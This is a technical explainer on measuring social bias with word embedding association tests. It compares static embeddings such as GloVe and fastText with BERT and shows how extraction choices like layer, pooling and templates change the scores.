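# How the way word vectors are extracted from language models changes measured social bias

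## What association tests measure and where their vectors come from

An association test measures social bias in word vectors, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words. It compares two groups of target words, such as men's and women's first names, by how close their vectors are to those of two groups of attribute words, such as words about careers and words about family. If the men's names are relatively closer to *salary* and *office*, and the women's names relatively closer to *wedding* and *parents*, the score is positive. Researchers usually interpret a positive score as a sign of a stereotype in the text the software learned from.

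Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) introduced the original association test, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. At that time, word vectors were looked up in a table. Newer models such as BERT, which Google researchers introduced in 2018, compute new vectors for every text and produce many for each word. Running the test on BERT therefore requires an extraction method, which is a full procedure for getting one vector per word out of the model. The choice of method affects how much bias is measured. In *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings*, Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020) measured gender, racial and religious bias at every layer of BERT and several similar models. They used bias measures other than WEAT and found that the amount of bias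 varied greatly with the layer.

### Words as points in space

A word embedding places each word at a point in a space of, typically, about 300 dimensions, so that words which keep similar company in text end up near one another. *Nurse* and *doctor* share many neighbours (*hospital*, *patient*, *ward*) and get similar vectors; *nurse* and *gravel* do not. A single one of the 300 numbers rarely means anything by itself. The angle between two vectors is more informative, and the usual measure of it is cosine similarity:

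cos(x, y) = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₙyₙ) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The numerator is the dot product of the two vectors, and ‖x‖ is the length of x, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction, and is 0 for vectors at a right angle. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the dot product is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. Multiplying either vector by ten doesn't change this value, because the cosine depends only on direction.

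*GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) describes one of several ways to produce such vectors. It starts by counting how often each word appears near each other word in a large body of text. The algorithm then adjusts the words' vectors until the dot product for any two words, plus a constant for each word, is close to the logarithm of the pair's count. The counts are then no longer needed, and the result is a table with one vector per word. The GloVe table that Caliskan and colleagues used has 2.2 million rows of 300 numbers each. It was built from 840 billion tokens (roughly, words) of web text, using a ten-word window to define "near".

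FastText builds on skip-gram, an older prediction method, by also using each word's spelling. Skip-gram moves through a text word by word and adjusts the vectors so that each word's vector has a high dot product with those of its neighbours and a low one with those of a few randomly drawn words. Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues (2016), in *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information*, kept this training but built each word's vector from pieces of the word. They put a marker at each end of the word and took every run of three to six characters, plus the whole word. For *where*, the runs of three are <wh, whe, her, ere and re> (*Dive into Deep Learning*, 2021), and the longer runs and the whole word <where> bring the total to 15 pieces. Each piece has its own vector, and the word's vector is their sum.

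FastText can therefore supply a vector for a word that never occurred in its training text, provided the word shares pieces with words that did. This is useful for association tests, which rely heavily on first names. Caliskan and colleagues had to drop several African American names because they were too rare in GloVe's corpus, and then randomly dropped as many European American names to keep the groups equal. FastText would have had vectors for all of them. However, names with similar spellings share part of their vectors. *Lakisha*, *Latisha* and *Tanisha*, all on WEAT's lists, share the piece "isha>", so some of the similarity between their vectors comes from spelling rather than from how people write about women with those names.

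The name "fastText" covers more than one way of computing a word's vector. *Advances in Pre-Training Distributed Word Representations* (2017) describes a later variant that adds the *average* of the vectors for a word's pieces to the word's own vector.

GloVe and both versions of fastText nevertheless all give each word a single vector after training, whatever sentence the word appears in. This vector is called a static embedding, and its weakness is that it merges all the uses of a word. Caliskan and colleagues ran into this problem with names like *Will*, which is also an ordinary English verb. In a companion analysis of names used by both sexes, they discarded the 20% whose vectors least resembled those of names.

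### One word's path through BERT

BERT gives a word a different vector, called a contextual embedding, in each text. It is a transformer, a type of neural network that processes text in a stack of layers. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) describe two sizes in *BERT*. The smaller, BERT-base, has 12 layers and uses vectors of 768 numbers, while the larger has 24 layers and uses vectors of 1,024.

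BERT has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, and its tokenizer splits a word without its own entry into several subwords. In the sentence "Latisha runs the office.", the name might be split into *La*, *##tish* and *##a*, where the double hash marks a piece that continues a word. The tokenizer also adds a special token, [CLS], at the start and a separator, [SEP], at the end. Counting the full stop, the sentence would then be nine tokens long.

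Each token then gets an input vector, the sum of three vectors that the model learned in training: one for the token itself, one for its position in the sequence, and one for whether it belongs to the first or second sentence (BERT accepts pairs). This sum is layer 0. It contains no information from the neighbouring words yet, so *La* has the same layer-0 vector here as in any other single-sentence input where it comes second.

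Layer 1 starts mixing information between positions through a mechanism called attention. It computes three shorter vectors from the vector at each position, called the query, key and value. To update the vector at *##a*, it takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position in the sentence, converts the nine results into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the nine values. BERT-base does this twelve times in parallel within each layer, with different learned queries, keys and values, and adds the combined results to the previous vector. A small network then transforms the vector at each position separately. After one layer, the vector at *##a* contains some information from *runs* and *office*. Layers 2 to 12 repeat the process, each starting from the mixed vectors that the previous layer produced.

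In BERT, each token's vector draws on the words on both sides of it. Devlin and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's GPT, in which each position can draw only on what stands to its left, so a name at the start of a sentence would take nothing from the rest of it. The difference comes from training. BERT's training program picked 15% of the tokens, hid most of them, and had the model predict the originals from the words on both sides. The top-layer vectors therefore serve to predict a token in its context, and there is reason to doubt that they are also good summaries of what a word means in general. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) compared the vectors that the same word receives in different sentences in BERT, ELMo and GPT-2. In every layer, a single static vector could explain on average less than 5% of the variance among a word's vectors, and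 those vectors resembled one another much less in the upper layers than in the lower ones.

The [CLS] token goes through the same twelve layers. It stands for no word, so its vector can only collect information from the other tokens. Devlin and colleagues use its final state as a summary of the whole input when they adapt BERT to classify texts. During the original training, it was used only to help predict whether the second of two sentences followed the first or came from elsewhere in the corpus. They add in a footnote that the vector is not a meaningful representation of a sentence without further training on a task. Association tests normally use the model without such training.

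BERT-base produces 39 vectors for *Latisha* in this sentence, because the name is split into three tokens and each has a vector at layer 0 and at each of the 12 layers above it. A name that stays a single token has 13. The [CLS] position has another 13 that could represent the sentence containing the name, although the one at layer 0 is useless for this because it is the same for every sentence.

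The test needs one vector, so the measurer has to reduce the 39 to one. The measurer can pool, or combine, the three subword vectors at each level. Bommasani and colleagues tried four ways: taking the average, the smallest value in each dimension, the largest value in each dimension, or the last subword's vector. Devlin and colleagues took the first subword's vector. Five ways of pooling at 13 levels give 65 candidate vectors for one name in one sentence, before anyone combines layers or changes the sentence.

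Such differences also appear outside the study of bias. Devlin and colleagues tried six ways of taking fixed vectors from BERT-base for the task of finding names of people, places and organisations in news text. The F1 score (out of 100) was 91.0 with layer 0 alone, 94.9 with the last layer, 95.6 with the second-to-last, and 96.1 with the last four layers joined end to end. They could tell which method was best because the task has correct answers to check against, which an association test lacks.

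### From reaction times to cosines

WEAT is modeled on the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which the psychologists Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz published in 1998. In the IAT, a person sorts words as quickly as possible using two keys. In one round, men's names and career words share a key, while women's names and family words share the other. In another round, the pairing is reversed. People tend to be faster when they already associate the words that share a key, so the difference in reaction time between the rounds measures the association.

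Caliskan and colleagues replaced reaction time with cosine similarity. To test how names relate to career and family, they used the word lists from an online IAT. The target words are eight men's names (John, Paul, Mike, Kevin, Steve, Greg, Jeff, Bill) and eight women's names (Amy, Joan, Lisa, Sarah, Diana, Kate, Ann, Donna). The attribute words are eight career words, including *executive*, *salary* and *business*, and eight family words, including *home*, *children* and *cousins*.

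Call the two sets of target words X and Y and the two sets of attribute words A and B. The calculation begins with one target word w at a time:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

This is the word's association. It is positive if the name lies closer, on average, to the career words than to the family words. The test statistic adds up the associations in each target set and takes the difference:

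s(X, Y, A, B) = sum of s(x, A, B) over all x in X − sum of s(y, A, B) over all y in Y

The effect size, d, puts this difference on a standard scale:

d = [mean of s(x, A, B) over X − mean of s(y, A, B) over Y] / standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over all w in X and Y together

To get a p-value, one pools the target words and divides them again into two sets of equal size, Xᵢ and Yᵢ, in every possible way. The p-value is the share of these divisions that give a larger test statistic than the real one:

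p = Pr[s(Xᵢ, Yᵢ, A, B) > s(X, Y, A, B)]

A small p-value means that a random division of the names would seldom separate them as well as the division by gender does. (In their prose Caliskan and colleagues describe shuffling the attribute words, but their formula re-divides the target words.)

On the GloVe vectors, the test of names against career and family gave d = 1.81 (p = 10⁻³). The online IAT, with about 39,000 participants, had given d = 0.72. This difference does not mean that the web is two and a half times as biased as the people who took the IAT, because the "subjects" in WEAT are words, as Caliskan and colleagues point out. The IAT's d describes people's reaction times, while WEAT's describes how sixteen names spread out in a single set of vectors and does not reflect variation between writers.

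They also repeated their tests with word2vec, another static model, trained on a Google News corpus. The career and family test scored 1.89, almost the same as before. The test comparing young and old people's names with pleasant and unpleasant words fell from 1.21 to −0.08. They attributed the drop to the small number of names and their rarity in the smaller corpus, which seems plausible. Still, the words and the formula were practically the same in both runs, while the source of the vectors had changed. Static vectors are very dependable in the narrow sense that repeating a test on the same vectors gives the same result. Nine years later, Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, ran the career and family test on word2vec's Google News vectors and got 1.89 again.

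### A worked example with four words

An example with only four names shows how d is calculated. Suppose John and Paul have associations of 0.10 and 0.06 with career over family, and Amy and Joan have 0.02 and −0.02. The men's mean is 0.08 and the women's is 0, a difference of 0.08. The overall mean is 0.04, and the four values deviate from it by 0.06, 0.02, −0.02 and −0.06. The squared deviations add up to 0.008. Dividing by three (one less than the number of names) and taking the square root gives a sample standard deviation of about 0.052. Dividing the difference in means by this standard deviation gives a d of about 1.55.

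Dividing all four associations by ten gives 0.010, 0.006, 0.002 and −0.002. The means then differ by 0.008 and the standard deviation is about 0.0052, so the effect size is still 1.55. A model in which gender shifts the cosines only slightly can therefore get the same score as one in which it shifts them ten times as far, as long as the names follow the same pattern. This matters for transformers because many of them show anisotropy, a tendency of all their vectors to point in similar directions, which can make the differences between cosines tiny.

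Subtracting the same amount from every association also leaves the score unchanged. If 0.20 is taken from each, all four names, including the men's, lie closer to the family words than to the career words, but d is still 1.55. Because the score is relative, it can't show whether men's names are close to careers, women's names are close to family, or both groups lean the same way and one leans further. One remedy is to include neutral words for comparison. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) lists their absence from many studies as a weakness, along with short word lists.

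WEAT's d is also not directly comparable to Cohen's d, although Ono and colleagues, like many others, liken the two. Cohen's d, for which 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 conventionally count as small, medium and large, normally divides by the spread within the groups. WEAT divides by the spread over all the target words, which grows as the groups move apart. Dividing by the within-group spread would give the four names a score of 2.83. WEAT's d, however, has a maximum. If all the men's names had one value and all the women's names another, d would be exactly 2 with a standard deviation that divides by the number of words. With the sample standard deviation, the maximum is a little lower, about 1.94 for sixteen names and 1.73 for four. Scores of 1.81 and 1.89 are therefore close to the highest the test can give.

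The choice between the two standard deviations changes d by only about 3% for sixteen names, but for the four names, d is 1.55 with one and 1.79 with the other.

The p-value has a minimum for a similar reason. There are only six ways to divide four words into two pairs, and for these names they give test statistics of 0.16, 0.08, 0, 0, −0.08 and −0.16. The real division gives the largest, 0.16. If it is included in the count of divisions that do at least as well, p is 1/6, or about 0.17, the lowest value possible with four words. The printed formula counts only divisions with a strictly greater statistic, so it gives p = 0 for the same data, which is no more believable. Sixteen names allow 12,870 divisions and a minimum p-value of about 0.00008. For word2vec, Caliskan and colleagues report 10⁻⁴ after rounding up, which is close to that minimum.

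### The choices in order

With static vectors, the formulas above are nearly the whole procedure. With BERT they are the last step. Ono and colleagues, for instance, collected up to 20 sentences for each word from a body of Wikipedia articles, ran them through BERT-base, and took the final layer. They averaged the subword vectors of the word within each sentence and then averaged the results over the sentences. Only then did they have one vector per word to put into WEAT. Someone else could have decided differently at each point, and the decisions come in roughly this order:

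1. Choose the model: a static table such as GloVe or fastText, where the next three steps fall away, or a transformer such as BERT.
2. Choose the text around the word. It can be nothing at all, a template sentence as in the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), or natural sentences from a corpus, as in the Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT). With several sentences, decide also whether to average the vectors before the test or to run the test many times and combine the scores.
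3. Choose the output that stands for the word: the [CLS] vector or the vectors at the word's own tokens, and in the latter case a way of pooling the subwords.
4. Choose the layer, or a combination of layers.
5. Decide whether to correct the vectors for anisotropy before taking any cosines.
6. Compute d and p, and report which standard deviation went into d and whether the real division counted towards p.

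## Choosing a static model or a transformer

Static models and transformers usually give different bias scores for the same words, and the gap is very wide on the test of names against career and family. In *Enhancing Bias Assessment for Complex Term Groups in Language Embedding Models*, Gray, Milanova and Wu (2024) ran the ten original WEAT tests on three transformers and on the GloVe vectors that Caliskan and colleagues had used. On the career and family test, GloVe again gave d = 1.81, while BERT gave 0.02, or almost no association. SciBERT, which has BERT's design but was trained on 1.14 million scientific papers, gave 0.40. BioBERT, which is BERT trained further on abstracts from the medical database PubMed, gave 0.23. None of the three transformer scores is statistically significant. GloVe's scores are significant on all ten tests, BioBERT's on three, BERT's on two and SciBERT's on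 none.

Gray and colleagues gave BERT each word on its own. They reasoned that context could not have affected the vectors, so the algorithms or the training text must have caused the lower scores. They suggested that the "more objective language" of Wikipedia and scientific articles might be the reason. Some of their results conflict with this explanation. On the test of flowers and insects against pleasant and unpleasant words, BERT scores 0.08 and SciBERT −0.01, but objective writing is unlikely to remove the association between flowers and pleasant words. BioBERT, which was trained on additional medical abstracts, scores higher than BERT on a test of European American and African American names against pleasant and unpleasant words (1.13 against 0.42).

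Even a word entered on its own has some context, because from layer 1 onwards its vector takes in information from the [CLS] and [SEP] tokens around it. The paper doesn't specify the layer or the method of pooling subwords, so we can't tell which of BERT's many vectors for each name produced the 0.02.

### A control with flowers and weapons

The flowers and insects test is a useful control because nearly everyone agrees on the right answer. España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño (2022), in *The (Undesired) Attenuation of Human Biases by Multilinguality*, chose it and the musical instruments and weapons test for this reason. They also gave the transformers single words. On flowers and insects, their English static models scored between 1.3 and 1.7, while BERT scored 0.5 at layer 0 and −0.1 at layer 11. On instruments and weapons, BERT's scores of 1.2 and 1.1 were much closer to the static models'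 1.3 to 1.6. Gray and colleagues' BERT scores follow the same pattern, at close to zero for flowers and insects and 0.96 for instruments and weapons.

One of the static models that scored 1.7 on flowers was trained on Wikipedia alone, so Wikipedia's sober language can't be the main reason for BERT's low score. España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño conjecture that building a word's vector out of subwords damages its meaning. They did not test this, but it would fit the difference between the two tests, since *gladiola* and *zinnia* are rarer than *piano* and *gun* and more likely to be split into subwords. Whatever the cause, a procedure that fails to detect the association between flowers and pleasantness can provide only weak evidence that BERT contains no stereotype about careers.

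The gap also appears outside English. *From co-creation to technical bias detection methods* (Kurpicz-Briki, Ikae and colleagues, 2026) translated the career and family test and ran it on fastText vectors and BERT-type models for Norwegian and Icelandic. The words were placed in template sentences for the transformers but not for fastText, so the comparison varies both the model and the input.

| Model | Type | Input | d, career and family |
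|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, English | static | single words | 1.81 |
| BERT, English | transformer | single words | 0.02 |
| SciBERT, English | transformer | single words | 0.40 |
| BioBERT, English | transformer | single words | 0.23 |
| fastText, Norwegian | static | single words | 1.15 |
| NorBERT3, Norwegian | transformer | templates | 0.25 |
| NB-BERT, Norwegian | transformer | templates | 0.41 |
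| TwHIN-BERT, Norwegian | transformer | templates | −0.38 |
| fastText, Icelandic | static | single words | 0.96 |
| IceBERT, Icelandic | transformer | templates | 0.04 |

The bias scores of the three Norwegian transformers differ even in sign. TwHIN-BERT, the only one with a negative score, was trained on social media posts. The kind of training text matters for static models too. *Are We Consistently Biased?* (Lauscher and Glavaš, 2019) reports that bias depends on the embedding model and is weaker in vectors trained on social media text.

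Transformers sometimes score higher than static models. On a Dutch test of disability and productivity, fastText scored 0.31 (not significant) and the Dutch model BERTje scored 0.55 (significant). Significance is hard to compare between the two families, however, because the transformer's score is based on many more data points. Each word fills several templates and each sentence counts as a separate target, which increases the number of data points without adding any names. NB-BERT's 0.41 on career and family is significant (p = 0.015), while the Norwegian fastText vectors' 0.66 on a test of gender and science is not (p = 0.11).

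### Sorting traits by race, gender and class

Measured bias differed in direction as well as size in a comparison of personality traits. In *Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings*, Charlesworth, Ghate and colleagues (2024) studied which traits are associated in language with combinations of groups, such as white women or poor men. They used the 50 most positive and 50 most negative trait adjectives from a list of about 400. For each trait, they computed the average cosine similarity with a list of words for rich people and subtracted the average for a list of words for poor people. They did the same for white and Black people and for men and women. The signs of these differences determined the combination of groups to which they assigned each trait.

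Suppose the average cosine of *honest* is 0.30 with the white words, 0.27 with the Black words, 0.25 with the men's words and 0.26 with the women's. It counts as a trait of white women, even though the gender difference is only 0.01. Unlike WEAT's d, this measure doesn't depend on the size of the differences. If one group's words lie slightly closer to all adjectives for any reason, that group can end up with most of the traits.

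Charlesworth and colleagues applied the procedure to three sets of static vectors: GloVe trained on 840 billion tokens of web text, fastText trained on Wikipedia, and a smaller GloVe set that they label "Wiki 6B". *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models*, however, lists the smaller set's training text as Wikipedia plus Gigaword, a collection of news reports.

For BERT, they put all three group identities into one sentence, such as "This is a rich African American woman", and extracted the vectors in three ways:

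- *First subwords, with template.* They took the top-layer vectors of the first subword of each group term (here *rich*, *African* and *woman*) and averaged the three. This follows Tan and Celis (2019), in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*.
- *Pooled subwords, with template.* They averaged all the subwords of each term first, so that *American* counts too, and then averaged the three terms, again in the top layer.
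- *Pooled subwords, no template.* They dropped the words "This is a" and averaged the group terms over the first four layers.

For the first two ways, the average covers only the group terms according to the methods section, but it also includes the template's own words according to a note to the results table.

The table gives the percentage of traits that went to each group. Each block of four adds up to 100, except the published figures for race and class under GloVe 6B, which add up to 97.

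| Group | GloVe 840B | GloVe 6B | fastText | BERT, first subwords | BERT, pooled | BERT, no template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 59 | 46 | 40 | 26 | 35 | 27 |
| Black men | 6 | 10 | 15 | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| White women | 30 | 21 | 24 | 61 | 56 | 45 |
| Black women | 5 | 23 | 21 | 6 | 7 | 19 |
| Rich men | 44 | 33 | 23 | 22 | 30 | 16 |
| Poor men | 21 | 23 | 32 | 11 | 7 | 20 |
| Rich women | 18 | 16 | 20 | 38 | 39 | 30 |
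| Poor women | 17 | 28 | 25 | 29 | 24 | 34 |
| White and rich | 57 | 43 | 34 | 59 | 69 | 43 |
| White and poor | 32 | 24 | 30 | 28 | 22 | 29 |
| Black and rich | 5 | 6 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Black and poor | 6 | 24 | 27 | 12 | 9 | 25 |

White men rank first under all three static models, while white women rank first under all three BERT methods. White and rich people lead in every column, though by only four traits in fastText.

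Charlesworth and colleagues conclude that static and contextual models generally give similar patterns. They compared the six columns with chi-square tests. Cramér's V, a measure of difference that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.18 for race and class, 0.19 for gender and class, and 0.24 for race and gender. They call these effects small, but all three are medium by Jacob Cohen's usual conventions, under which a medium effect in a table with four rows starts at a V of about 0.17 and a large one at about 0.29. V also doesn't reflect which group comes first, so a value of 0.24 is little reassurance to a researcher asking who the default person is in English. The answer would be "white men" with GloVe and "white women" with BERT.

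To explain the reversal, they suggest that static vectors capture the dominance of "default" groups, in which both identities are powerful. BERT processes all the identities in one sentence, so it may pick up "marked" groups, which stand out because they combine a powerful identity (white or rich) with a less powerful one (female).

The figures give little support to the explanation that BERT singles out unusual pairings, such as white women or rich women. In total, men receive 65%, 56% and 55% of the traits under the static models and 33%, 37% and 36% under BERT. This shift towards women accounts for almost the whole reversal. With the first BERT method, 67% of traits go to women and 87% to white people. If gender and race were unrelated, white women would get 67% of 87%, or 58%, and they get 61%. For the other two methods, their expected shares are 57% and 46%, and their actual shares are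 56% and 45%. Rich women get 38%, 39% and 30%, compared with expected shares of about 40%, 43% and 29%. If the explanation were right, both groups should have a clear surplus, and they don't. The procedure is also poorly suited to finding a surplus, because it averages a trait's association with class over white men, Black men, white women and Black women, which obscures any special link to rich women.

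The race and class results don't separate the static models from BERT. White people's share is 89%, 67% and 64% under the static models and 87%, 91% and 72% under BERT. The large GloVe table gives results similar to BERT with templates, while the two smaller static models give results similar to BERT without them.

Charlesworth and colleagues also claim that results are consistent within each model family. The leading group is the same throughout each family for gender and race, but not for gender and class. In FastText, poor men rank first with 32%, followed by poor women and then rich men, while rich men rank first in both GloVe tables. In BERT without a template, poor women have 34% and rich women 30%, although the published table prints the 30 in bold as the highest. Rich men therefore lead in two of the three static-model columns, and rich women in two of the three BERT columns.

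The BERT column without a template differs from the other BERT columns in several ways, but we can't tell whether removing the template caused the differences, because Charlesworth and colleagues also switched from the top layer to the first four layers. Testing BERT without a template at the top layer, and with a template at the first four, would have separated the two effects.

### The check against occupational statistics

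Charlesworth and colleagues validated their procedure on occupations, for which objective data exist, unlike for whether men or women are more honest. They sorted 143 occupations by the same method and compared the result with the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2022 figures on who holds these jobs and what they pay. The procedure assigned 59% of the occupations to white men, compared with 48% in the statistics, and 9% to Black women, compared with 5%. The largest gap was for white women, with 20% in the vectors and 37% in the statistics.

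They report that the distributions don't differ significantly, with a chi-square of 7.53 and p = 0.06 for race and gender. Entering the percentages as if they were counts out of 100 gives exactly that chi-square. Using counts out of the 143 occupations instead gives a chi-square of about 10.8 and p of about 0.01, so the vectors do appear to underrepresent white women.

The evidence on individual occupations is stronger than Charlesworth and colleagues suggest. The vectors and the statistics put 57% of occupations in the same race and gender group, which they count as no better than chance. Their test assumes a chance rate of 50%, as if there were only two groups. There are four, and given how many occupations fall into each, agreement by chance would be about 37%. When they kept only occupations with a clear majority, for instance those with under 30% or over 70% women, agreement rose to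 69%.

The check used only the large GloVe table, not BERT, so it supports the method on static vectors but can't show which family of models is right about gender. A next step would be to run the 143 occupations through the three BERT methods. Men hold the majority in 58% of these occupations, so if BERT also assigned most of them to women, its preference for women in the trait test would look like an artefact of the vectors.

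### What else differs between the families

Switching from GloVe to BERT changes much more than whether a word's vector depends on its context, and any of the other changes could affect the measured bias.

The most obvious difference between the models is their training text. The large GloVe model was trained on web pages, and BERT was trained on English Wikipedia and a collection of books. Charlesworth and colleagues describe BERT's text as Wikipedia and web pages, which makes the two sound more alike than they are. In their results, white people's share of the traits falls from 89% in the large GloVe model to 67% in the small one, which uses the same algorithm but different text. That drop is about as large as the average drop in men's share between the static models and BERT.

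The models also differ in vocabulary. In the large GloVe table, almost every name or flower term has its own vector, while BERT builds rarer words from pieces that also occur in unrelated words. BERT's vocabulary depends on the version, too. Gray and colleagues used one that distinguishes capital letters, while Charlesworth and colleagues used one that doesn't.

The training objective may be the most important difference for a test built on cosines. GloVe's dot products reflect how often words occur together, so if women's names often appear near family words, this affects the cosines in WEAT more or less directly. BERT was trained to predict hidden tokens, which doesn't require a meaningful cosine between the vector for *Amy* in one input and the vector for *wedding* in another. BERT could therefore have learned the stereotype thoroughly, and use it when filling in a blank, without WEAT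 detecting it.

GloVe vectors also have fewer dimensions than BERT-base vectors (300 versus 768). Cosines between random directions cluster more tightly around zero as dimensions increase, with a standard deviation of roughly 1/√n for n dimensions, or 0.058 for GloVe and 0.036 for BERT-base. Shrinking all cosines by the same factor doesn't change the effect size d, so dimension alone is unlikely to explain a fall from 1.81 to 0.02.

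Researchers often change the input along with the model. Charlesworth and colleagues' study compares a trait with single words such as *woman* in the static runs, but with three-part phrases such as *rich African American woman* in the BERT runs. A fairer static version would average the GloVe vectors for the four words in that phrase and compare the trait with the average.

### Holding the training text constant

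To isolate the effect of extraction, one would first train a static model and a transformer from scratch on the same text, using several random seeds for each. The transformer produces many vectors per word, so the next step is to average a word's vectors over all its occurrences in that text, as *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (2022) does to make one cosine measure fit both kinds of model. Both models then have one vector per word, drawn from the same sentences, and can be tested with the same WEAT lists and formula. One would then keep the transformer fixed and vary only the extraction, by presenting words alone, in templates or in natural sentences, and by taking vectors from different layers. If the WEAT effect size d varies as much across these extractions as it does between the transformer and the static model, then whether a model is static or contextual explains little of the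 variation in measured bias.

España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño's results contain a small version of this last comparison. BERT's layer 0 is a static table, since its entries don't depend on the neighbouring words. It has the same training text, vocabulary, objective and number of dimensions as the layers above. On flowers and insects it scored 0.5, well below the 1.3 to 1.7 of the ordinary static models. So at least part of the gap was present before the model used context. But layer 0's score is very uncertain, as resampling the word lists gave it a 95% interval from −0.3 to 1.1.

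They also compared static vectors with a transformer trained on similar text. They trained the static vectors on 1.8 billion English words from CC-100, a web corpus that corresponds to the training text of XLM-R, a transformer for 100 languages. The static vectors scored 1.3 on flowers and insects. XLM-R scored 0.0 at layer 0 and 0.2 at layer 11, even though its English training text was about 30 times as large. The two models also differ in the number of languages they cover. *Global Voices, Local Biases* (2023), a study of 24 languages, found that models for a single language reflect human biases more closely than multilingual ones. Static vectors trained on nine languages at once still scored 1.3 in English, but with an interval from 0.2 to 1.5.

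Gray and colleagues trained fastText, GloVe, word2vec and BERT on the same three random samples of Wikipedia, making nine models of each kind. They wanted to know how stable the methods are, so they used WEAT and their own variant, SD-WEAT, to compare how widely the scores spread across the nine models. They did not analyse whether BERT's scores were higher or lower than the other models'. Each sample had about 19 million words, under 1% of what BERT normally learns from, so their BERT models were probably poor. They also removed common function words for the static models but not for BERT, so the training text was not quite identical.

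In *Comparing Gender Bias in Lexical Semantics and World Knowledge*, Ge, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested gender bias scores from static and transformer models against a 1990 survey of gender stereotypes and the 1990 census. They trained word2vec from scratch on 30.6 million words of 1990s American English and continued training four transformers of similar size (BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet) on the same text. For each adjective or occupation, they measured how much closer its vector was to the average of the male words than to that of the female words, using straight-line distance instead of cosine. They then calculated R², the share of the variation in the survey or census figures that these scores account for.

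Word2vec reached an R² of 0.099 for the adjectives and 0.284 for the occupations. The adjective score is low, leaving 90% of the variation in people's ratings unexplained, but every layer of every transformer did worse on the adjectives before the extra training. Afterwards, of all the layers in the four transformers, only BERT's layers 1 to 5 beat word2vec on both adjectives and occupations.

The transformers had an advantage in this comparison because they kept everything they had learned before. BERT had trained on some 3.3 billion words, about a hundred times the 1990s sample, so its success in the lower layers could come from the additional text. Its upper layers had the same advantage and still did no better than word2vec on both measures, which the additional text does not easily explain. Whether the transformer or the static model came closer to people's stereotypes depended on the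 layer from which Ge and colleagues took the vectors.

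## Choosing the text around the word

A transformer gives a word a different vector in every text, so anyone who runs an association test on a transformer has to choose a text for each word. Researchers use three kinds: the word alone, a bleached template (a sentence meant to add no meaning, such as "This is Amy."), and natural sentences that people wrote for other purposes. On the test of male and female names against career and family words, BERT scored 0.02 when Gray and colleagues entered each name alone, but it has scored as high as 0.92 with names in Reddit comments. The text is one of the larger differences between those two measurements, but not the only one.

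### The word alone

Entering single words keeps the test closest to the original WEAT and avoids disputes over which sentence to put them in. *Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes* (2024) describes a typical version, in which BERT receives only its opening token, a word such as *woman* and the separator. The researchers then compute WEAT at every layer and report the average effect size.

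This assumes that the model has a sensible vector for a word without a sentence. BERT was trained on long passages, so a lone word is unlike nearly everything in its training data. Schuster, Dinisor and colleagues (2024), in *Profiling Bias in LLMs*, ran a relevant check using a psychological dictionary that classifies words as high or low in warmth and competence. To find a direction for warmth in the vector space, they averaged the vectors of high-warmth words, such as *friendliness*, and subtracted the average for low-warmth words. They did the same for competence. Then they counted how many of about 2,000 other words from the dictionary fell on the side that matched their dictionary classification.

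Schuster and colleagues tried four inputs: sentences generated by a Llama 3 model, dictionary examples, Reddit comments, and the word with no context. BERT did much worse with no context than with any kind of sentence. GPT-2 did much worse with the Reddit comments, while the accuracy of Llama-3-8B hardly depended on the input. Because this task has right answers, BERT's result is fairly good evidence that its vector for a lone word has lost some of the word's meaning. That may also help explain why BERT's vectors for single words did not link flowers with pleasantness. Schuster and colleagues did not report how measured gender bias changed across the four inputs.

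### Bleached templates and SEAT

May, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, introduced the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which places WEAT's words in template sentences. Each name goes into eight of them:

- "This is Adam.", "That is Adam.", "There is Adam." and "Here is Adam."
- "Adam is here." and "Adam is there."
- "Adam is a person." and "The person's name is Adam."

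Attribute words go into similar sentences, such as "There is love." and "They are evil." The model turns each sentence into one vector, and the WEAT formulas use these vectors in place of word vectors. May and colleagues chose sentences with little content because they wanted to measure the model's associations with the name itself, not with the situations in which the name usually appears.

The study tested seven models. CBoW averages the GloVe vectors of the words in a sentence. InferSent, GenSen and the Universal Sentence Encoder are older networks built to represent whole sentences, and ELMo, GPT and BERT were the newest at the time. For BERT, the study used the 24-layer version and took the top-layer [CLS] vector, even when the input was a single word.

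| Model | Career and family, word alone | Career and family, templates | Flowers and insects, word alone | Flowers and insects, templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBoW (GloVe) | 1.81 | 1.74 | 1.50 | 1.56 |
| InferSent | 1.78 | 1.69 | 1.56 | 1.65 |
| GenSen | 1.84 | 1.63 | 1.24 | 1.22 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder | 0.02 | 0.83 | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| ELMo | −0.45 | −0.38 | −0.03 | 0.42 |
| GPT | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.81 |
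| BERT | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.62 |

None of the career and family scores for ELMo, GPT and BERT is significant, though a coding error affects the ELMo figures. On the flowers test, templates raise the scores of GPT and BERT to significant levels, so for these models a template seems to bring out an association that is not detected when the word appears alone. BERT's career and family score stays near zero even with templates.

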